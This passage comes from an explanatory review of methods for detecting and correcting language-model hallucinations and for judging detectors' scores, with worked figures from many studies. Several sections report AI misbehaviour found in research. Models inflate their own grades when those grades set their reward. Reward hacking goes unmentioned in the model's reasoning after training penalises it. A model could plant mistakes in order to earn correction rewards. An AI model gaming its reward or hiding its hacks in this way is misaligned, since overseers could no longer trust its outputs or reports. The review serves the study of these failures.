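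In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio. The share of wrong answers fixed must be more than 3 times the share of right answers broken if 25% of answers are wrong, and more than 19 times if 5% are wrong. Reitich also shows how much these rates depend on the set-up. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 of its wrong answers and broke 10 of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

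Polat and colleagues derived an equivalent formula and saw signs of the effect when they applied their database lookup to 35 physical constants. Two weaker models improved, from 91% to 97% and from 89% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 started at 100% and fell to 97% and 94%. None of these changes is statistically significant, but a model that makes no errors can't gain from correction. Both drops came entirely from false alarms and disappeared once the researchers corrected an outdated reference value. On isotope half-lives, the same system raised Sonnet 5's accuracy from 88% to 99%. A developer therefore needs to know the model's error rate on the questions at hand, not just how good it is overall.

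The most detailed measurements come from medicine. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions and GPT-4.1-mini check each claim against the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote whatever the checker rejected, up to three times. The researchers ran the system repeatedly with different search settings and reviewed all 606 rejections by hand, with a doctor confirming the real hallucinations. Only 284 were hallucinations, and 235 were mistakes by the checker. (The rest involved other sources or older guidelines.)

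Many of these rejections were of repeated claims. If each claim is counted once, the system fully fixed 38 of 59 hallucinations and turned 15 of 75 wrongly rejected claims into errors. That makes f about 0.64 and d 0.20, much better than in the invented example. Correction had introduced 35% of the real errors that the checker still rejected in the final answers.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduces hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", but this counts only errors that the checker noticed. When the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, the results implied that about 3.2% of all accepted claims, or around 450, were wrong. Adding the 284 detected hallucinations gives about 740 false claims before correction. At the rates above, the system would fix about 180 of them and create about 50 new ones, leaving roughly 600.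 That would be a reduction of about a fifth, with most of the remaining errors in claims that never reached the corrector. This estimate is rough, because the 3.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.7%.

From the same counts, q is just under 2%, r is about 39%, and the break-even error rate is a little over 1%. About 5% of the claims were false, so the system was worth using.

### How to test a corrector

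The totals before and after correction aren't enough to estimate f and d. Reitich cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have broken 8 right answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 wrong ones. A test should therefore compare each claim with its corrected version and report how many wrong claims were fixed, how many stayed wrong, how many right claims were kept, and how many were broken.

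The test needs plenty of correct text, with its results reported separately. Suppose that 5% of claims are false and the corrector fixes 18% of them. If it also damages 0.95% of the true claims, it adds as many errors as it removes. A test on 100 true claims can't rule out that much damage, even if the corrector damages none of them, because the actual damage rate could still be as high as 3%. (With no failures in n trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/n.) Ruling it out would take more than 300 true claims with no failures.

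Two trivial correctors should be part of every comparison. One changes nothing, and the other deletes every claim the detector flags. For 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, the detector and corrector from the invented example would give these results:

| Action on flagged claims | True claims left | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 950 | 50 |
| Replace | 935 | 65 |
| Delete | 903 | 20 |

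Here, replacement is worse than doing nothing on both counts. Deletion removes 30 false claims but also about 47 true ones, which may be acceptable in a medical summary but not in a travel guide. Deletion can't add a false claim as long as the remaining text keeps its meaning, so a more elaborate corrector is worth using only if it keeps more of the true content. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting both the newly supported claims and how much of the original's supported content survived.

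The judge should be independent of the detector that guided the corrections. Masimov and colleagues' system stopped once its checker flagged nothing more, which happened in 85% to 95% of cases. That could happen because the correction had removed the error, made the claim too vague to reject, or introduced a new mistake that the checker missed.

Finally, the scoring program has to recognise a right answer however the model phrases it. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied models that revise their own answers. Some first attempts were marked wrong only because the program could not find an answer in the text, so a second attempt in a cleaner format looked like a successful correction. Where this problem was common, it affected accuracy more than real changes of answer did. Polat and colleagues had a similar problem at first. Their system appeared to raise accuracy on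 the physical constants from 84% to 99%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when they fixed the program that read the numbers.

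## Using a detector as a training reward

A corrector has to run every time the language model writes an answer. A developer could instead use a detector's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model itself learns to make fewer errors or to repair them. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming, where a short program can check an answer. Factual claims are harder to score, because training can require millions of scores and a grader with web search is slow. A trained detector can produce each score almost immediately.

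### Training a model to repair its own claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and uses probes as its detectors. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activations of AI models.

To get labels, they had Gemma write about 77,000 long answers to questions from LongFact++, the set that Obeso and colleagues built. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out nearly 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. A claim counted as a hallucination only if both checks found it unsupported, which happened for 23% of claims. For each hallucination, Gemma then received a fresh prompt that contained the answer and pointed out the doubtful claim, which it could maintain, retract or correct. Gemini judged that 69% of the retractions succeeded, but only 15% of the corrections.

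The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. Each probe is a small neural network that can combine information from many tokens.

| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the claim without adding a new error |
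| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part that is wrong |

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, Gemma writes answers, and the localization and classification probes flag any claim that scores at least 0.7. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 repairs in a separate context. The correction and retraction probes score the repairs, and training makes those that score above the claim's average more likely. The reward applies only to the repairs, not to the original answer. Training ran for 360 steps.

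An unreadable or overlong repair gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0. For the rest, the rewards are

correction: s

retraction: 0.65 × (s − λ)

where s is the probe's score. (The rules also clip extreme scores and limit corrections that aren't specific enough to 0.65.) The number λ starts at 0 and rises whenever more than 40% of the repairs are retractions. Without it, a model could earn easy rewards by retracting everything. A retraction with a score of 0.9 earns 0.59 when λ is 0 but only 0.46 when λ is 0.2, so a correction with a score of 0.5 becomes the better choice.

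The results during training show why this mattered. They are averages over three test runs, with one repair per flagged claim.

| Training steps | Caught hallucinations replaced correctly | Caught hallucinations retracted correctly | Wrongly flagged true claims left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

By step 60, Gemma was retracting half of the caught hallucinations and replacing fewer than at the start. It later shifted towards replacement, presumably because of λ. About 53% of repairs succeeded at both step 60 and step 360, so the extra training mainly turned retractions into replacements.

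As the last column shows, training had a serious side effect, with the model changing almost every true claim that the detector flagged by mistake. This happened because none of the published rules rewards maintaining a claim, and the correction and retraction probes were trained only on repairs of false claims.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On 999 test questions, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The paper's appendix has the figures needed to trace this reduction through each stage:

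| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, writing alone | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained Gemma, continuing from text that includes its repairs | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same answers, after counting what the repairs fixed and damaged | 7.4 | 13 |

The system leaves a flagged claim in place and inserts the repair after it, often beginning with "actually, let me check that", so the reader sees both the error and the repair. Gemma then continues from there. Most of the reduction in hallucinations comes from what Gemma writes after the repair. Goodfire's summary for a wider audience, *Features as Rewards*, suggests that later claims no longer build on the error, and that the repairs may also make the model more careful in general.

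Much of this improvement doesn't require training. Untrained Gemma had 31% fewer hallucinations with the same detector and its own repairs inserted than without them. Training and the choice of the best repair account for the other 27 points. To choose a repair, the system has Gemma write 32, takes a majority vote on whether to correct or retract, and keeps the highest-scoring repair of that kind. By the appendix's figures, choosing among 32 adds only about one point over using a single repair. A developer who used the trained model without probes would get only the 10% reduction.

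Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on successful repairs. With the same detector, this reached 39% but didn't reduce hallucinations in the model's own writing. Reinforcement learning was clearly better, although they tested the fine-tuned model only once.

Of every 100 hallucinations in the text with repairs, the detector caught 56. Gemma replaced about 12 of these correctly, retracted 20 and mishandled 24. In one correct retraction, Gemma withdrew its claim that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. The Commission blocked it in 2019. Some of the replacements don't give a correct version of the false claim. For instance, Gemma replaced a citation that Gemini considered false with a general remark about research on cancer metabolism, and Gemini counted the claim as fixed. In one mishandled case, Gemma had invented details about *Eisner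 v. Macomber*, a real Supreme Court case, and its retraction cast doubt on whether the case existed.

The last row of the table subtracts 3.1 successful repairs per answer and adds 0.9 true claims that the system altered. This count is strict, because retracting a true claim makes an answer less useful but not false. At these rates, the break-even formula gives an error rate of about 5%. Hallucinations made up 16% of the claims here, so the repairs were worthwhile for Gemma, but they might not be for a much more accurate model.

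The detector's recall was only 56%, even though the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In use, the probe read the trained model's activations and used spans from the localization probe instead of Gemini's, but the untuned threshold of 0.7 can explain most of the gap. The detector's precision was 0.85, and it wrongly flagged only about 1.8% of the claims that weren't hallucinations. If the scores for hallucinations and other claims follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 1.8% imply a recall of about 54%. A lower threshold would catch more hallucinations, but Gemma would then alter more true claims.

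### The cost and the checks for side effects

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to score the repairs would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 steps, at 32,768 repairs per step and $35 per 1,000 searches. The probes cost $3,818 in GPU time, about 90 times less. This comparison leaves out the labels used to train the probes, which would have cost roughly $58,000 at the same search price, with one search for each batch of ten claims and one for each graded repair. Including the labels, the method is five to six times cheaper for a single training run. The saving grows if the developer reuses the probes.

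A model can reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims, but Gemma made almost as many per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6). With repairs in the text, the number fell to 59.1. Even then, claims that weren't hallucinations rose from about 46 to nearly 50, though some of these may come from the repairs.

Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest drop was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The other results are only limited evidence that training did no damage. Untrained Gemma scored 23.3% on the MATH benchmark in this evaluation, against a published score of 83.8%, and a test that misses most of a model's ability could easily miss damage to it. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts and scoring could explain such gaps.

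In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs, so the training did not noticeably change the quality of the writing. These answers had no repairs inserted, however, and readers may dislike frequent interruptions. In about 3% of the answers with repairs, the interruptions derailed the text. For example, Gemma retracted its claim to know of the real case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then alternated between discussing the case and denying that it knew of it.

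The main weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, using the same prompts and tools. The evaluation therefore can't reveal any mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and respond that they checked more than 500 random examples by hand, using independent web searches. This is a useful safeguard, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. Verdicts from a second, unrelated grader would be more convincing.

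### Why a higher score can mean less truth

A model trained against a detector may learn to write text that the detector scores well instead of becoming more accurate. The detector's AUROC is a poor predictor of this, because it is measured on text the model wrote before training, and training changes what the model writes.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

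new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose a model writes correct, wrong and vague repairs, and the detector scores the vague ones slightly too high:

| | Correct (score 0.8) | Wrong (score 0.2) | Vague (score 0.9) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.33 |
| β = 0.3 | 62% | 33% | 4% | 0.60 |
| β = 0.1 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 0.81 |
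| β = 0.02 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 0.89 |

Before training, this detector's AUROC for telling correct repairs from the rest is 0.99, because vague repairs are too rare to lower it much. As optimisation gets stronger, the average score keeps rising, but the share of correct repairs rises at first and then falls sharply. A developer who looked only at the score would choose the worst of the three trained models.

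Goodfire's rule that vague repairs earn no reward guards against this failure. The researchers also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so that only the text could affect the score. If the probes had read the activations of the model in training, that model could have raised its reward by changing its activations without writing better repairs.

There is some evidence that these precautions worked. With no repairs inserted, the detector's recall was 62% on untrained Gemma's answers and 61% on the trained model's. The reward probes also selected equally good repairs with either the original model's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues accept that this could change with more training.

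The same method can increase hallucinations if the detector is worse, as happened in an earlier version of the project that used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward. The researchers attribute this to how poorly the ratings distinguished good repairs from bad ones, but they give no figures and found the experiment too expensive to repeat. A test on untrained Gemma supports their explanation. Using the probes to pick the best of 256 repairs raised the success rate from 17% to 34%, while using Gemma's written ratings raised it to only 22%.

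The most extreme case is a model that sets its own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarize news in one sentence. They compared rewarding the model with an outside score, with an outside score while it also wrote a grade that didn't affect the reward, and with its own grade. They also argue theoretically that if an honest answer can earn at most r, which is less than 1, and the model can always give itself full marks, then doing so earns at least 1 − r more than the honest answer.

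The models behaved largely as this predicts. When Llama's own grade was the reward, it gave its summaries about 0.95, but their actual score was about 0.05. With an outside reward, the actual score was about 0.20. On average, grades for summaries exceeded actual scores by 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not affect it. Some of this gap is an artefact, because the actual score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary scores well below 1. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence that the reward encouraged inflated grades. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the self-rewarding models' grades were only about 0.20 too high. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its reward at the same time. None of the tasks involved hallucinations,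 and a model cannot write its own score when a separate detector grades it. The study therefore supports keeping the detector separate from the model being trained, but it does not show that every detector fails.

### Teaching a model to hide or plant mistakes

Training against a visible sign of bad behaviour can remove the sign and leave the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, in a small run where training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

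If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. No production model came from this run.

Something similar could happen with hallucinations, although the run did not concern them. Suppose a detector looks for expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning. These are a useful warning, but penalising them could teach the model to leave them out while still making the doubtful claims.

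Rewarding corrections carries a different risk, though so far only a conjectural one. The essay *AI Mistake Seeding* suggests that a model might learn to make easy mistakes so that it can earn rewards by correcting them later. Suppose a correct answer earns a, a mistake earns m and a later correction earns c. If the model receives the total reward for two turns, making a mistake and correcting it beats answering correctly twice whenever

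m + c > 2a

With a = 0.8 and c = 1, a mistake would need to earn more than 0.6, so the problem arises only if the grader scores both mistakes and corrections generously.

The essay acknowledges that developers usually reward only the latest response. A model then loses reward for making a mistake and gets no credit for that mistake when a later response corrects it. The essay suggests that a tendency to make and correct small errors could still survive through an outer loop, such as repeated rounds of training in which the model writes the conversations for the next round. The tendency would fill the next round with errors to correct. The essay presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments on language models to support it.

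In Goodfire's method, Gemma writes the claims that it later earns rewards for repairing, but training compares repairs of the same claim with one another, so Gemma gains nothing from a claim that is easy to repair. Hallucinations in its own writing also fell, whereas planting mistakes to repair would have increased them.

### Rewards that protect detail

Rewarding the answer itself is a more direct way to reduce errors. The simplest reward is the share of claims that are correct, but an answer with one safe claim would get full marks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for Llama 3.1 8B that discourages such answers. Their grader is a faster version of VeriScore, an existing tool that splits an answer into claims and checks them with Google Search. It takes less than 5 seconds per answer instead of 2 minutes. The reward is

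F / (T + 1) + u log(1 + F) + v B

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights u and v determine how much detail and preference count.

The researchers add 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalises very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.5 on the first term, while an answer with 30 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.97. An answer with no claims scores 0. The table shows averages over six benchmarks, with v set to 0.1 wherever the reward includes preference.

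| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| With detail (u = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With both (u = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
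| With both (u = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues present a reward with three terms, but their main result comes from the version that gives detail no weight. Answers became more detailed even with the first term alone. The larger problem was irrelevant content. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, a model called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail without also rewarding preference made this problem worse, which explains why the version with the highest share of supported claims produced the least popular answers.

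Chen and colleagues also trained Llama with an older method, using fixed pairs of better and worse answers chosen for factual accuracy and similar length. This raised the share of supported claims to 67.8%, almost the same share as in their main result, but GPT-4o preferred the answers only 37.8% of the time. A developer who looked only at factual accuracy would have considered the two models about equally good.

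In the main version, the number of unsupported claims in the model's own writing fell by 51%, without a detector or corrector running afterwards. For Goodfire's trained model, the reduction was 10%. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the models, questions and graders differ, but a gap this large suggests that a developer who wants fewer errors should reward the answer as well as the repairs. Rewarding repairs is still useful for teaching a model to withdraw a claim it can't fix. Chen and colleagues' result also needs confirmation, because they used the same checking method in training and evaluation, though with different underlying models, and no human checked the verdicts.

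## Reading a detector's score

Developers usually choose a detector by its published score, whether they want it to highlight claims, guide a corrector or supply a reward. But the same detector can score very differently on a test with a different share of hallucinations or a different way of labelling them.

### One detector at three base rates

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

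precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Many benchmarks contain about as many hallucinations as correct claims, but a good model produces fewer hallucinations than correct claims. The table shows a detector's results for 1,000 claims. The AUROC is calculated as if the scores for hallucinations and for correct claims follow bell curves of equal width.

| Hallucinations in 1,000 claims | Caught | Correct claims wrongly flagged | Precision | AUROC |
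|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.965 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.965 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.965 |

In the last row, 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms. The AUROC stays the same because it compares one hallucination with one correct claim at a time, so the number of each doesn't affect it. This makes it useful for comparing how well detectors rank claims, but it doesn't show the number of false alarms.

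Real detectors have the same problem. The probe that Prasad and colleagues used for training had a precision of 85% when 16% of claims were hallucinations. Its precision would be 62% at a base rate of 5%, and 24% at 1%, if its recall (56%) and false-positive rate (1.8%) stayed the same. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a similar example for detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, a combination of several detectors had a precision of 13%, compared with 57% for a rival detector, AIDE-ProGAN, because the combination wrongly flagged 9.4 times as many real images.

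If 95% of the claims in a test are false, a detector that flags every claim has a precision of 95%, and a perfect detector has 100%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that a test in which nearly every item is a hallucination provides almost no evidence about performance at a low base rate, because it barely measures the false-positive rate.

A developer can estimate the base rate in use from the share of claims that the detector flags:

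π = (share flagged − F) / (R − F)

If the detector in the table flags 14% of claims, the base rate is 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. A small error in the false-positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the false-positive rate were really 12%, the base rate would be only 2.6%. Recall and the false-positive rate can also change with the model or the subject.

### Precision at a fixed recall, and calibration

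For the detector above, at a base rate of 1%, raising the threshold until recall fell from 90% to 50% would raise precision from 8% to 49%. Reaching 90% precision would mean catching only 16% of hallucinations. A developer can't work out these figures from the AUROC of 0.965 alone.

Precision at a fixed recall is therefore the more useful figure when someone has to act on the flags. A hospital might require a recall of 90% and then ask how many false alarms its doctors would have to review. If the system deletes flagged text automatically, it makes more sense to fix the precision and report the recall. Either figure should be reported with the base rate, the threshold, and the data used to choose the threshold. *HalluScan* (2026), for instance, chooses its threshold on a separate validation set.

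Calibration matters when users see the score as a probability. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims it scores 0.9 are hallucinations, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the claims into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of hallucinations, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. Suppose one bin has 80 claims with an average score of 0.1, and 20% of them are hallucinations, while the other has 20 claims with an average score of 0.8, and 60% of them are hallucinations. The error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12.

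Calibration doesn't carry over to a new base rate either. On a benchmark where half the claims are hallucinations, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the claim is a hallucination. If only 5% of the claims in actual use are hallucinations, the developer has to multiply those odds by 5/95, which gives about 0.47 to 1, or a probability of 32%.

### High scores for flagging everything

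Some summary scores do change with the base rate, but in a way that can give a useless detector a high score. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of hallucination metric, from word overlap to a grader, on the output of 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They also measured how well the metrics agreed with the labels in existing datasets.

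One of these datasets, Begin TC, contains 3,805 chatbot replies that are supposed to rely on a supplied text. About 82% of them are hallucinations.

| Metric | Replies flagged | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (a trained evaluator) | 3,804 | 0.74 |
| K-BertScore (similarity in meaning to the source) | 3,804 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble of five metrics | 3,804 | 0.74 |
| Critic (a classifier trained on dialogue) | 3,704 | 0.74 |
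| GPT-4o mini as a grader | 1,993 | 0.71 |
| Q² (asks questions about the reply and compares answers) | 2,069 | 0.51 |

The weighted F1 is the average of the F1 for hallucinations and the F1 for correct replies, weighted by how common each is. A detector that flags every reply has a precision of 82% and a recall of 100% on hallucinations, for an F1 of 0.90. Its F1 for correct replies is 0, so its weighted F1 is 0.82 × 0.90, or 0.74.

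The grader scored lower although it was clearly better. The published totals imply that it caught about 62% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 9% of the correct replies, while three of the metrics above it in the table flagged all but one reply.

Kulkarni and colleagues call this kind of success a "mirage" and attribute it to the metrics' limited ability to detect hallucination. Their choice of thresholds probably contributed. For metrics that give a continuous score, they used the threshold with the highest weighted F1, and for a weak metric on a dataset like this one, that threshold flags everything. On a balanced set of dialogues, the consistency evaluator and K-BertScore flagged only slightly more than half of the replies.

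The grader had the highest average weighted F1 across five datasets, at 0.74. Kulkarni and colleagues also recommend the ensemble, which averaged 0.73, but it flagged all but one reply on two of the datasets. A detector can do well on one dataset and poorly on another. Critic, for example, scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues but only 0.49 and 0.53 on two parts of HaluEval, where guessing would score about 0.5.

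The choice of metric could also change which models looked truthful. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their K-BertScore but improved their results with Critic and the grader.

The area under the precision-recall curve has a similar weakness. It summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a random detector's expected score is roughly the base rate of hallucinations. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. On one model, the detector RadFlag had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73. Because 76.5% of the model's answers were hallucinations, random scores would have reached about 0.77.

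### Labels from word overlap

A detector's score also depends on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. Many studies of question answering have used ROUGE-L, a measure developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer, and computes an F1 score from the length of that sequence. Researchers commonly count an answer as a hallucination if its F1 is below 0.3.

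This rule penalises long answers. If an answer of n words contains the whole reference of m words, its F1 is

2m / (m + n)

With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination, even if it is right. For example, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 against the reference "1813". The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

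*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of three sets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible and included either no examples or five. The researchers then scored the same detectors twice, once using labels from ROUGE and once using labels from GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference.

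To find out which labels were better, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The paper reports rates, but the counts below reproduce them exactly:

| Labels | Hallucinations flagged (of 70) | Correct answers flagged (of 130) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.957 |
| Grader | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.957 |

The grader is clearly better, but neither precision is an estimate for ordinary answers, because the researchers drew the sample around cases where the two methods disagreed. They also counted refusals as hallucinations. The appendix describes the sample as consisting of conflicting cases, which can't be literally true. If the two methods had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have flagged each hallucination, and the two recalls would add up to 1. (The paper also refers at one point to ROUGE's "high precision", which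 contradicts its own table.)

On the full set of NQ-Open answers that Mistral gave without examples, ROUGE accepted 7.8% and the grader accepted 39.0%. At least four in five of the answers that the grader accepted therefore counted as hallucinations under ROUGE. The change of labels had a large effect on the detectors' AUROCs in this setting:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Grader labels | Above-chance signal lost |
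|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 69% |
| eRank (how spread out the activations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 | 58% |
| Eigenscore (how much activations vary between repeated answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 | 55% |
| Perplexity (based on average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 | 76% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 32% |

The drop of "up to 45.9%" in the abstract is for perplexity. Janiak and colleagues calculated it by dividing the fall of 0.268 by the new score, 0.584. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives 31%. Neither percentage accounts for guessing, which scores 0.5. Perplexity scored 0.352 above chance with ROUGE labels and 0.084 above it with the grader's labels, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

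This was also the largest drop in the paper's main comparison of six detectors, two models and three question sets. Of the 36 AUROCs, 28 fell and 8 rose. For Llama, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01. The gap between the two kinds of label usually shrank when the prompt included five examples, probably because the models then gave answers closer in form to the short references. With examples, ROUGE accepted 28.1% of Llama's NQ-Open answers and the grader accepted 29.2%, compared with 24.2% and 43.2% without them.

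Other automatic similarity measures would not have solved the problem. Janiak and colleagues also tried BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval, and for answers written without examples in the prompt, all four had a lower AUROC than ROUGE at predicting the grader's labels. Labels from a larger model, GPT-4.1, closely matched those from GPT-4o mini on the three question sets, but matched less well on a fourth, TruthfulQA, which the researchers dropped.

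### Answer length as a detector

Answer length ranked first under ROUGE labels in the last table because those labels depend heavily on length. The scores of several detectors that are more elaborate also correlate with length. For Eigenscore, the correlation was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and for semantic entropy it was 0.44 and 0.63.

Janiak and colleagues illustrated the problem by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The paper doesn't name the detector, but the starting figure matches perplexity with ROUGE labels. Repetition adds no information about whether an answer is true, but it can change the label. For example, "Published in 1813" has a ROUGE score of 0.5 against "1813", so it is labelled correct. Written twice, it scores 0.29 and is labelled a hallucination.

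Length still has some predictive value with the grader's labels. The table shows average AUROCs when the prompt included five examples.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

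Variation in length did nearly as well as semantic entropy on Llama, but not on Mistral. Without examples in the prompt, its score fell to 0.675 on Llama and 0.530 on Mistral. Some of its success may come from refusals, since a refusal like "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer like "Paris". Refusals made up more than a quarter of Llama's supposed hallucinations on NQ-Open and SQuAD. But they can't explain all of its success, because variation in length did even better on TriviaQA (0.806), where Llama refused only 95 questions.

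How well answer length signals a wrong answer also depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked Mistral for brief answers, its wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its right ones. When they asked for detailed answers, right and wrong answers were almost identical in length, so length would have been useless as a detector. Accuracy also fell from 70% to 60%.

According to the main text, answer length contributes to hallucination, but according to an appendix, it is not a direct cause. The appendix is more convincing. In another experiment, making 1,000 questions vaguer lowered accuracy from 66% to 56% and made the answers longer. Difficult questions probably lead to both errors and long answers. A detector that relies on this pattern could be useful for short trivia answers, but there is little reason to trust it on a detailed report.

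### Tests with different settings

Even studies that avoid ROUGE are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists the original tests of 16 detectors, which have little in common. For example, one detector was tested on biographies written by GPT-3, and another on true and false statements with OPT-6.7B and Llama 2. Li and colleagues therefore ran all 16 on the same answers, from four main models and 17 datasets, including summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. They used GPT-4o mini to label every answer and excluded refusals.

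Test settings can change which detector scores higher. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with labels from GPT-4o mini, as did Janiak and colleagues. In Janiak and colleagues' test without examples, semantic entropy scored 0.83 and perplexity 0.79. In Li and colleagues' test, semantic entropy scored 0.71 and perplexity 0.91, so a developer would choose a different detector depending on which paper they read.

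The two studies differ in their prompts, treatment of refusals, and number of sampled answers (ten for Janiak and colleagues, five for Li and colleagues). Li and colleagues also replaced the model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing, because a common choice didn't work on their system. They did not test which of these differences caused the reversal.

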